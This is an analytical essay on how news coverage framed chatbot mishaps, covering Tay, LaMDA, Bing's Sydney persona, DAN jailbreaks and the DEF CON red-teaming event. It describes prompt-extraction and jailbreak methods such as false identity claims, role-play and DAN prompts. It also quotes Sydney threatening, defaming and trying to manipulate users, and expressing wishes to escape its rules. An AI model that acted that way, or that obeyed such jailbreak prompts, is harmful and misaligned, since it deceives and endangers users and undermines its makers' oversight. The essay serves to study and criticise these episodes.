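# How early press coverage of chatbot mishaps framed what counted as AI risk

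## What news framing is and how chatbots were covered before 2022

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Between 2022 and 2024 chatbots became a mass product, and news organisations reported many mishaps: leaked data, invented facts, threats to users, safety rules that users bypassed with their prompts, and suicides that families linked to chatbot conversations. Reporters had to decide what kind of story each mishap was. Their decisions bear on a wider dispute over which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention, the harms existing systems already cause or a possible future catastrophe. People who study the news describe this kind of influence with two concepts, framing and agenda setting, which both predate these chatbots by decades.

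### Framing

The usual definition of framing comes from *Framing* (1993), by the communication scholar Robert Entman. He wrote that to frame something is to pick out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them prominent in a text, so that readers are more likely to notice, find meaning in or remember them. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though many frames do only some of these things. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy.

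A frame's omissions can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. When they described the same options by deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people dying, only 22% took it. Two news stories about the same event rarely differ only in wording, as these descriptions did, because their facts usually differ too. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read.

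Suppose a parcel company puts a chatbot on its website. A customer types that he is a depot manager running a test. The chatbot then prints a stranger's home address, a promise of a £50 refund the company does not offer, and a remark that it is tired of following rules. A reporter could write this up in at least four ways.

| Frame | Opening sentence | Culprit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A parcel company exposed a customer's home address to a stranger this week. | The company, for giving the chatbot access to the address | An investigation by the data protection regulator, perhaps a fine |
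| Consumer | A parcel company is refusing to pay a refund that its own chatbot promised. | The company, for putting an unreliable product in front of customers | Compensation, and testing before release |
| Security | A man got past a chatbot's safeguards with one false sentence. | The man, and the engineers who left the gap | A repair, and prosecution if he broke the law |
| Loss of control | A chatbot broke its rules and declared that it was tired of them. | The machine, and the industry that built it without understanding it | Limits on building more powerful systems |

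Each opening sentence is based on the facts, but the loss-of-control version omits the man's lie, and the security version omits why a parcel-tracking chatbot could access a stranger's address. Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", meaning that it shows which interests competed to define the story. The frame of the parcel chatbot story would depend largely on whether the reporter first called the company, a privacy lawyer or a researcher who worries about machines escaping human control.

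### Agenda setting

Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people and governments think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw were the first to test the idea empirically, during the 1968 American presidential campaign, and published their results in 1972. They asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the news available to those voters. The answers closely matched the previous month's coverage, McCombs later recounted in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*. He counts more than 300 studies since then. Most of their comparisons between the media's ranking of issues and the public's show a correlation of +0.50 or higher, where +1 means a perfect match.

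A correlation between coverage and public concern cannot show which influenced the other, since editors also respond to their readers' worries. Laboratory experiments provide better evidence because researchers control what people watch. Heavy coverage does not always sway the public. McCombs cites the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, where saturation coverage did not persuade Americans that the affair was a good basis for judging the president's performance. He explains the variation by people's "need for orientation", which is high when a topic seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. In one set of results, the correlation for newspapers was +0.29 among people with a low need and +0.68 among people with a high one. If that pattern carries over to technology, the press had unusual influence over early opinion about chatbots, which many people began using before they knew much about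 how they worked.

Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how agenda-setting research expanded from the prominence of issues to the prominence of an issue's attributes, which brings it close to framing. For AI, that means asking both how much attention the subject gets and which of its dangers people think of.

### How a chatbot goes wrong

Most of the chatbots in the news from 2022 onwards run on large language models, which are programs that engineers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write by repeatedly predicting a piece and adding it to the text. Companies then train it further on sample answers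 and on people's ratings of its answers, so that its output reads like a helpful assistant's.

That basic procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. If a user asks for the biography of a little-known lawyer, the likely continuation includes a degree, a firm and some dates, because lawyers' biographies contain those things. If the training text held little about this lawyer, the details may well be wrong, but they will read as fluently as correct ones. Hallucination is the common name for a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. Giving the model a search engine reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The parcel chatbot's £50 refund could arise the same way, because customer-service writing often mentions refunds.

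A jailbreak is a user's wording that gets a chatbot to break the rules its maker set. Makers instil those rules partly through training and partly through written instructions, which the model receives as text before the user's message. The user's message is also text and can make a rule-breaking reply more likely, for example by claiming that the user is a depot manager or by asking for forbidden information as dialogue in a play. The training text contains many disgruntled employees and rebellious robots, which is enough to explain the remark about being tired of rules. Taken alone, the remark is poor evidence about what the system would do next.

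The terms "hallucination" and "jailbreak" both frame a chatbot mishap by suggesting who or what is at fault. "Hallucination" puts the fault inside the machine, as a kind of illness, whereas "defective product" would put it with the seller. "Jailbreak" implies that the user did something wrong. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, observed that a frame becomes very powerful once it is part of a widely accepted term, because anyone who uses a different term risks losing credibility.

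### Near-term harm and catastrophic risk

People who argue about AI tend to sort its dangers into near-term harm and catastrophic risk. Near-term harm is damage that existing systems already do or could soon do, such as privacy breaches, false statements or encouragement of self-harm. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most readers would class the privacy, consumer and security versions of the parcel story as near-term harm and the loss-of-control version as catastrophic risk.

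Scholars made similar, though not identical, distinctions before the chatbot boom. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics, who divided negative AI stories mainly by scale. "Existentially spectacular" stories were about a superintelligent machine taking over, while "individually threatening" ones were about people's livelihoods and safety. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) divide the debate by time, between a vaguely defined future and a present in which benefits and risks are already visible.

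The everyday labels mix up timing, scale and certainty. "Near-term" refers to timing and "catastrophic" to scale, so a single event can be both, as it would be if a criminal used an existing model to disable a country's hospitals. Anyone who expects dangerously capable systems within a few years regards loss of control as a near-term problem. Biased hiring software may do modest damage in each case and a great deal in total. Certainty is a separate matter from timing and scale. Investigators can usually establish that a data leak happened, but when someone dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, the chatbot's part in the death may stay in dispute. Jailbreaks are perhaps the hardest to classify, because the same trick might produce a rude poem or, from a capable enough model, help with a weapon.

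The labels are still worth knowing because campaigners and officials used them when they argued, especially about the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to near-term harms.

### AI in the news before ChatGPT

News about AI was mostly favourable before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs from thirty years of the *New York Times*, and found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level, but this trend is based on only 231 mentions over the whole period. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on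 another label, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the mentions it identified were wrong.

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found a closer balance between benefits and risks in 399 articles from five American newspapers, published from 2009 to 2018. Benefits appeared in 52.9% of the articles and risks in 47.6%. Reporters wrote in some detail about misuse, job losses and privacy, but only vaguely about threats to human existence. About 61% of the articles covered a single event rather than a broader trend, an approach that suits product launches and would suit mishaps equally well. *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski, 2022) found that coverage in Germany also depended on events and strongly emphasized AI's economic value, based on 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021.

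Companies supplied much of this material. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry provided 33% of the individual sources, almost twice the academic share, but the press release applies the same figure to articles. The American papers relied more heavily on business sources, which Chuan and colleagues found in 64.7% of the articles they coded, compared with 29.1% for scientists. Even in medical coverage, *The AI doctor will see you now* (Bunz and Braghieri,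 2022) found a tendency across 365 articles to present AI systems as outperforming human experts.

A small number of journalists wrote much of the press coverage of AI. Nguyen and Hekman collected 3,098 articles published between 2010 and 2021 by the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. They counted 1,098 authors, but a handful of what they call "A.I. alpha journalists" dominated, and one of them, Cade Metz, wrote nearly 200 articles. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites research that found similar concentration among experts, with ten scholars taking up 70% of the media space in the United States and Britain.

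Coverage was already becoming less favourable before 2022. Nguyen and Hekman found that it grew more critical over the decade, and that more than half of their articles mentioned at least one of four dangers: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation. Their word lists covered only those four dangers, so they did not measure how often the same outlets wrote about loss of control. A broader weakness of this research, which Ryazanov and colleagues point out, is that many of the largest studies use the *New York Times* as their main source of data, while much of the public reads free websites. The effect of framing on readers is also uncertain. In an experiment reported in the thesis *From Skynet to Siri*, students read articles that framed AI as social progress, as runaway science or as both. Those who read the combination had stronger positive emotions, but the frames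 otherwise made no discernible difference to what the students felt or thought about AI.

### Tay

One chatbot did cause a scandal in these years. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Some users discovered that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and had it post racist and sexist lines. It also produced offensive posts that users had not dictated, including a reply that the Holocaust "was made up". Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch.

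Early coverage sometimes cast the program itself as the wrongdoer. The next day, Ingram (2016) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that Tay "quickly turned to the dark side". A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, instead blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". A day later, in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the tweets and attributed them to a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". He also took "full responsibility" for failing to foresee the attack, and said Tay would come back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

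Reporters could draw two stories from that statement, an attack by outsiders and a failure by the company. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, led with the apology. The BBC's report *Tay* also covered the apology but drew its moral from the attack, saying that Tay's views came from "nurture, not nature" and that the episode confirmed that people on the internet can be cruel. The frame contained all four elements of Entman's definition: offensive speech was the problem, trolls the cause, their cruelty the moral offence, and withdrawing the product the remedy.

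The explanation had some merit, because Microsoft had designed Tay to improve through conversation, so hostile users could affect what it posted. But Microsoft chose that design, and a story about trolls leaves little room to ask why the company exposed the program to anonymous strangers with so little protection. Trolls would be harder to blame for the output of chatbots released from 2022 onward. A large language model completes most of its training before its public release, and one person's messages do not ordinarily change the answers the next person gets. A user can provoke such a chatbot into producing something vile, but the company trained the model that produces it.

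## June 2022 to February 2023: chatbots reported as characters, from LaMDA to Bing's Sydney

Tay mostly made news for repeating what trolls fed it. Later chatbots could produce whole paragraphs about their own loneliness and ambitions, and from June 2022 many reporters wrote about them as characters with feelings and motives.

### LaMDA

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a large language model Google built for conversation. Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to test it for prejudice, for instance against particular religions. Lemoine kept asking about religion out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he told NPR, in a report Michigan Public carried as *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). Other replies described loneliness and a fear of being switched off. Lemoine posted a transcript under the title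 "Is LaMDA Sentient?", and on 11 June the *Washington Post* published a profile of him. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules.

Follow-up stories presented LaMDA as a character. *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022) summarised the *Post*'s article under a headline that likened LaMDA to a "kid that happened to know physics". *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reported Google's accusation that Lemoine had tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot, and his reply that LaMDA had asked him for one and he had only made the introduction. Its headline ended "the bot hired the lawyer". In August, *Newsweek* ran a profile titled *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine* (Guterl, 2022).

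In *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, Kahn (2022) reported for *Fortune* that almost all specialists rejected Lemoine's claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts" and pointed out that LaMDA had learned from transcripts of human dialogue, so it was no surprise that it could imitate one convincingly. Someone who asks such a model about its soul will get the sort of thing people say about souls. Google said hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and nobody else had thought it seemed alive.

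Specialists disagreed about who had misled Lemoine. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, described the affair as a wake-up call about how easily people confuse intelligence with consciousness, but he did not think OpenAI's own statements had added to the confusion. The linguist Emily Bender ridiculed that denial. Her criticism had some basis, because four months earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted that large language models might be slightly conscious, and Lemoine's belief was an extreme version of that idea.

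The story had no obvious victim, so people attached different dangers to it. Lemoine was worried about LaMDA, while the ethicists in Kahn's article were worried about people who might not realise they were talking to software. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, predicted that more and more people would perceive consciousness in chatbots and that they would not agree about it any time soon. Timnit Gebru, the team's other former leader, argued that the controversy drew attention from the harm AI systems do to people. Her complaint resembles the distraction hypothesis, except that the supposed distraction was machine consciousness rather than extinction. Kahn also thought the affair got much of its publicity because Google had removed Gebru in 2020 and Mitchell in 2021, which made any later suspension of a Google AI researcher news.

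### BlenderBot 3 and ChatGPT

Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the web, to American users on 5 August 2022, with a warning that it was likely to make untrue or offensive statements. Within days, its replies to users and reporters had called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, creepy and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. The risks in these stories were misinformation and offensive speech, much as with Tay. The replies about Zuckerberg were the most popular, and their humor depends on imagining that the program had an opinion of its boss.

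OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached about 100 million users in two months. It gave reporters less of a character to write about. O'Brien reported in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, an Associated Press article from the following February, that ChatGPT usually declined or dodged when users tried to provoke it. Early criticism therefore focused on false statements and bias, which were the standard worries about chatbots at the start of 2023. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" in December and warned people not to rely on it for anything important. Mollman also mentions conservatives' alarm that ChatGPT had written an admiring poem about President Biden but not one about Trump.

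### Bing Chat, 7 to 17 February 2023

On 7 February, Microsoft (2023) launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model and was promoted as "an AI copilot for the web". Only a limited group of testers could use it, and everyone else had to join a waiting list. An independent researcher, Dmitri Brereton, soon found factual errors in Microsoft's launch demonstration. Reporters covered his findings, and for a few days accuracy was the main complaint.

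Each conversation began with instructions from Microsoft that the user could not see. On 8 February a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got the chatbot to print them with a typed request. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, did the same and posted the result on Twitter. The instructions called the chatbot Sydney. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reprints a version of the list, in which Microsoft directs Sydney to be "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging", to keep its name secret, and to refuse to reveal or change its rules. BGR reported that Microsoft had confirmed that the rules were real and that Sydney was the internal code name of an earlier chat project. Reporters could now contrast Bing, the product, with Sydney, a character who seemed to be hiding inside it.

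Testers then began posting their arguments with Bing. One wanted to see the new *Avatar* film, and Bing replied that the year was still 2022 and the film was not out yet. When he objected, the chatbot demanded an apology and added, "I have been a good Bing." The programmer Simon Willison, who collected several of these exchanges, treated Bing's errors as ordinary hallucinations.

On 14 February, von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him. The chatbot could search the web, so it could find his posts about its rules. Its reply correctly listed his public personal details and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. He also posted the chatbot's line "My rules are more important than not harming you." The same day, *Fortune* ran Pringle's (2023) *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered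 Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, whose headline went on to say the chatbot "feels sad and scared".

On 15 February *The Verge* called Bing "an emotionally manipulative liar". Its list of offences, excerpted in beSpacific's *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar*, included sulking, gaslighting users and claiming to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams. The Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien had been asking the chatbot about news coverage of its mistakes. Its replies denied the mistakes, compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. When Microsoft declined further comment on 16 February, O'Brien treated the chatbot as he would a human source, reporting that "Bing itself agreed to comment" and printing its request that the AP not "cherry-pick the negative examples".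 The comment was poor evidence, since the same statement included the line "I don't recall having a conversation with The Associated Press."

Also on 16 February, the philosopher Seth Lazar posted a screen recording in which the chatbot's output included "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" before the messages vanished. That day, the *New York Times* published online its technology columnist's two-hour conversation with the chatbot, and it put his column on the front page the next day.

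On Friday 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited testers to five turns per session and 50 per day. It announced the limits in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, which defined a turn as one question and one reply. The following Tuesday it raised them to six and 60, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. It relaxed them further over the next few months.

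### Kevin Roose's change of mind

The columnist, Kevin Roose, had written a week earlier that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He withdrew that verdict in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) and described two personas: a "cheerful but erratic reference librarian", which most journalists had met in their first tests, and Sydney, which he compared to a moody teenager trapped in a search engine.

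Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that holds repressed desires. Its reply included "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive." When he asked further questions, it described fantasies about hacking computers, spreading misinformation, engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, though a safety filter removed the most extreme ones within moments. After about an hour, the chatbot began to declare its love for Roose. He said he was happily married, but it insisted that he was not. He also asked for help buying a rake, and it gave competent advice before declaring its love again.

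In the column's most consequential passage, Roose wrote that he no longer considered factual errors the biggest problem with these models. He now worried that the technology would "learn how to influence human users", sometimes persuading them to do harm, and that it might eventually become able to carry out dangerous acts of its own. Within one paragraph, his concern moved from a defect in a search product to manipulation and then to loss of control. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had changed his view in a similar way a day earlier. When he read about the *Avatar* exchange, he treated it as another factual mistake. After talking to Sydney himself, he decided that the whole focus on facts was "missing the point".

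Roose was careful to tell readers that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, that it could only write about hacking and not do any, that most people would never use it this way, and that he knew it was not sentient. The previous year he had rolled his eyes at Lemoine. But his evidence that the chatbot could dangerously influence people was thin, since it had tried to persuade him to leave his wife and had failed completely. The conversation did unsettle him enough that he had trouble sleeping afterwards, even though he knew how the software worked. A lonelier or less informed user might have reacted quite differently, and in that respect his worry about influence was better founded than his worry about dangerous acts.

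Other journalists wrote about more familiar dangers. An article from The Conversation, republished by Daily Maverick, warned that truth would become even harder to find if search engines behaved like Sydney. Much of the coverage named no risk and treated the chatbot's behavior as entertainment. Headlines gathered by Google News included "Microsoft is making Bing Chat less crazy" and one about a chatbot that "dreams of stealing nuclear codes".

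### Why Bing produced these replies

In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, posted on the evening of 15 February, Microsoft blamed long conversations, writing that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It added that the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft also wrote that most people would never run into this and that 71% of testers had given Bing's AI answers a thumbs up.

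This explanation fits the second half of Roose's evening well, since another romantic declaration is a likely continuation of a conversation that already contains pages of them. But O'Brien received defensive replies after only a few questions, and von Hagen got his threat by asking what the chatbot knew about him. The success of the five-turn limit doesn't settle the matter, because Microsoft made another change at about the same time. Roose told the podcast host Derek Thompson that the chatbot had stopped answering questions about its feelings and its rules. That change alone could have ended most of the scandals. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien that it was "disingenuous" of Microsoft to treat the failures as a matter of tone when the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

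Microsoft's executives also maintained that only public testing could have uncovered such behaviour. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that these things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yet in November 2022 a user in India had complained about an earlier version on Microsoft's own support forum, quoting replies from Sydney that included "You are irrelevant and doomed." If that post was genuine, Microsoft had an example of such behaviour about eleven weeks before the launch.

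Some critics blamed Roose. Pirate Wires (2023) called the *Times* conversation "dishonest in its framing and execution", while accepting that the transcript was authentic and complete. The transcript shows a determined interviewer. Roose introduced the shadow self, asked for answers that were "as unfiltered as possible", and told the chatbot that hypothetical destruction broke no rules. When it replied with a request to drop the subject, he wrote that exploring extreme urges could be healthy. He therefore bears much of the responsibility for the dark fantasies. But he did not ask for a declaration of love, and he tried several times to change the subject. His technique also cannot explain the chatbot's replies to a user who only wanted to see *Avatar*.

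Sean McGregor, writing for the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, gave the most detailed explanation of how Sydney came to behave as it did. He compares a chatbot to an actor in improvised comedy, who is supposed to accept whatever a partner proposes and add to it ("Yes, and"). Microsoft's hidden instructions set the scene with a helpful, positive character called Sydney. Roose then proposed that this character had a dark hidden self, and the model had to produce text consistent with both. When the conversation went too far, a separate safety program apparently replaced the reply with a refusal, which became part of the scene the model had to continue. As Roose's messages piled up, they outweighed the refusals and the original instructions, turning Microsoft's character into what McGregor calls "Sydney noir".

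The wording of the transcript supports him. Roose suggested that a shadow self might wish to see images or change its rules, and the monologue that followed contained both wishes. It also included a wish to "escape the chatbox", which Pringle (2023), in *'I want to be alive 😈'*, put in her headline as something Bing was telling users it wanted. The word "chatbox" appears in Microsoft's hidden instructions, under which Sydney's action "is limited to the chatbox". Later Roose suggested that the chatbot's makers were afraid it would become too powerful and betray them, and the next reply repeated his sentence almost word for word.

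McGregor writes that hidden rules, earlier messages or the statistics of human speech on the internet can account for every reply. But they would account equally well for a calm refusal to discuss its shadow self, so they don't explain why Bing's chatbot behaved as it did. ChatGPT used similar technology and rarely insulted anyone, so the difference must lie in how each company had trained or instructed its model.

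Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed an explanation for the contrast with ChatGPT in the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT extensively on people's ratings of its replies. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had taken a newer and more powerful OpenAI model, GPT-4, and hurriedly adapted it on sample dialogues without training it on ratings. Microsoft later confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4. Gwern also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against a rushed release because the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. This explanation accounts for the contrast better than the others do, and it makes Sydney look like the result of a business decision.

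The post that started that discussion, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, took a more alarming view. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published it on 15 February. A "misaligned" system pursues something other than what its makers intended, or at least behaves as if it does. Hubinger was surprised at how poor the fine-tuning appeared to be, and raised the "scary hypothesis" that such failures might be harder to remove from larger and more capable models.

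Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, brought this reading to a mass audience in *TIME*. He called language models "alien" and compared their safety training to a smiley-face mask that stays on until an unexpected prompt knocks it off. He said Sydney was "a warning shot" and the type of system he expected to become "existentially dangerous". Von Hagen told the magazine that many people had dismissed warnings about AI as the product of too much science fiction, but that more people were noticing the danger now that it was part of a consumer product. Later that year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation before the US Senate.

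Bing plainly did things that its makers did not want, so in the broad sense it was misaligned. Leahy's prediction also requires some reason to think that the threats came from goals the system would pursue if it had the means, and the transcripts give little sign of such goals. The threats tracked what was in the conversation or the search results. In Roose's chat, a request for a rake was enough to return the chatbot to shopping advice, at least briefly. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about the risk of an AI catastrophe, guessed that the chatbot was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before". He thought that it did not itself pose even a remote risk of global catastrophe. He was disturbed that nobody could say with confidence why it behaved as it did, while companies raced to build more powerful systems. This is a better argument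 than Leahy's because it doesn't depend on what Sydney was. Karnofsky also expected Microsoft to fix the behaviour easily, and feared that this would be falsely reassuring.

People worried about catastrophic risk disagreed about whether the coverage helped them. In the forum discussion *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world?*, one participant took the headlines as a sign that the public might be open to the idea that AI is harmful overall. Another expected people to remember that Microsoft had simply shut the chatbot down. Gwern was later more pessimistic, arguing in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, by definition, so anyone who is not already worried can call it a minor bug that engineers patched. Gwern therefore calls the term "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Sydney fits that description, since Leahy and Microsoft's executives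 saw the same replies and kept the opinions they already held.

### Criticism of human-like language

Many of the complaints about this coverage concerned its verbs. In the transcript, the chatbot's monologue about wanting to be alive comes after "If I have a shadow self, I think it would feel like this" and a reminder that "this is not the real me". Roose's column kept the "if" but left out the reminder. The headline on the *Times* transcript, "I Want to Be Alive", left out both, which made a hypothetical speech that Roose had asked for read as a confession.

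Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica called it "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing Chat had emotions. Willison (2023) reposted the remark on the day of Roose's column. McGregor was more concerned about responsibility. The AI Incident Database's policy is to avoid human terms for AI systems, and he regarded blaming the chatbot for its own actions as society's greatest danger. He wanted people to treat a system's output as intended by whichever person or company is responsible for moderating it. A headline about a chatbot that feels sad and scared leaves out the managers who decided to release it in February.

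The human-like wording could even help the company. In TheWrap's *The Wacky, Unhinged Bing Chatbot Is Still Good for Microsoft's Business*, an unnamed Microsoft employee called it "a win" that people were writing about Bing at all. The long-stagnant Bing app almost overtook Google's in downloads one Saturday that month. A story about a leaked address or a false statement in a financial summary would hardly have had that effect.

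Some of the criticism asks too much, however. McGregor broke his own policy to write about improvisation because readers needed the comparison, and he conceded that "hallucination" is a humanising word with no good replacement. "Threatened" is a fair description of the message von Hagen received, because a threat can frighten its reader whatever produced it. But "wanted" and "felt" attribute mental states that none of the reporters had evidence for, and a disclaimer doesn't undo that. Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?*, a later attack on Roose for crediting ChatGPT with "emotional intuition", accused him of wanting it both ways. That is harsh, but his 2023 column does tell readers that Sydney is not sentient after many paragraphs in which Sydney confesses, fixates and reveals secrets.

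### Sydney after February 2023

The articles about Sydney became training material for later chatbots, because AI companies train their models on text from the web. By the spring of 2023, that text included Sydney's transcripts and thousands of reactions to them. Gwern argued that any model trained on it would contain a readily available "Sydney" character. In August 2024, users got a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not been trained as an assistant to write in Sydney's voice, including a rant about Roose. This shows that the model had learned the character, but it is much weaker evidence that Sydney would appear without being prompted, since these users had asked for it. Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat, had also produced Sydney-like threats in February 2024, again after users set out to provoke them.

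In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), Roose described his attempts to repair his reputation with chatbots. He wrote that the systems had learned to link his name with the demise of a famous chatbot, and so "they saw me as a threat". The computer scientist Mark Riedl told him that chatbots are "highly suggestible" and that models can memorise text from the internet. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason replied that a chatbot's professed hatred of Roose meant only that "I hate that guy" was the internet's most common response to his name, though he gave no count of those responses. Roose and Bjarnason agreed that the hostility came from the training text, but eighteen months after Sydney they were still arguing over whether to describe it as a point of view.

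## December 2022 to 2024: jailbreaks, reported as pranks and as security failures

Some people encountered Bing's Sydney persona after asking only an ordinary question, but ChatGPT users had by then deliberately created a rule-breaking character. Over the next year, reporters treated jailbreaks as entertainment, as a public safety problem and as an embarrassment for businesses, sometimes all in one article.

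### DAN

In December 2022, a 22-year-old college student posted a prompt on Reddit that got ChatGPT to answer as "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now". When the prompt seemed to stop working, other users wrote new versions, and one went viral in February 2023. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) took a mostly amused tone. Its examples included DAN's claim that the CIA killed President Kennedy and a prediction that machines would outgrow human control on 21 December 2045 at 11:11 a.m. A more serious example was a reply that called DAN's thoughts on Hitler "complex and multifaceted".

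The people behind DAN mostly said they were enjoying themselves. One told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that it was "just a fun task" to see whether the filters would hold. Several also complained that OpenAI had made ChatGPT too restrictive, which put the fault in the rules and made breaking them a kind of protest. Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database suggested that the users were helping OpenAI by showing it which security holes to patch. That April, Fortune (2023) similarly described a small community of Reddit users, tech workers and professors who exposed possible security holes.

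Headline writers preferred to present DAN as a villain. The *Post* used "evil twin" in its headline, as did Tom's Guide in *ChatGPT's evil twin 'DAN' shows the dark side of AI*, which contrasted Sydney's "relatively harmless" declarations of love with DAN's potential for "serious trouble". Its tamer examples included advice on cheating at poker. Know Your Meme's *Who (or What) Is ChatGPT Dan?* (2023) compared DAN to Mr Hyde. Like much of the Sydney coverage, these comparisons suggest that the chatbot has a suppressed wicked self. Further down, the *Post* gave a better explanation, that ChatGPT was "more of a people-pleaser than a rule-follower". This describes a product weakness that users can exploit, and it doesn't require the chatbot to have a hidden self.

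### DEF CON

Six months later, the White House encouraged people to do much the same thing. DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, hosted a public exercise in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. Eight companies supplied their models. *Why AI companies are turning their chatbots over to hackers* (Capelouto, 2023) reported that the White House had secured their commitments. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 2,244 participants and 164,208 messages. KQED reported that President Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, tried to manipulate a chatbot herself.

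Official support changed how coverage portrayed jailbreakers, who were now part of the remedy. Axios' *Thousands of hackers are throwing the world's cyber arsenal at AI models* (2023) described hackers breaking chatbots "with the blessing of the White House". The stated aim was also more serious than DAN's. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), a participant's account, describes that aim as testing the chatbots' potential for real-world harm.

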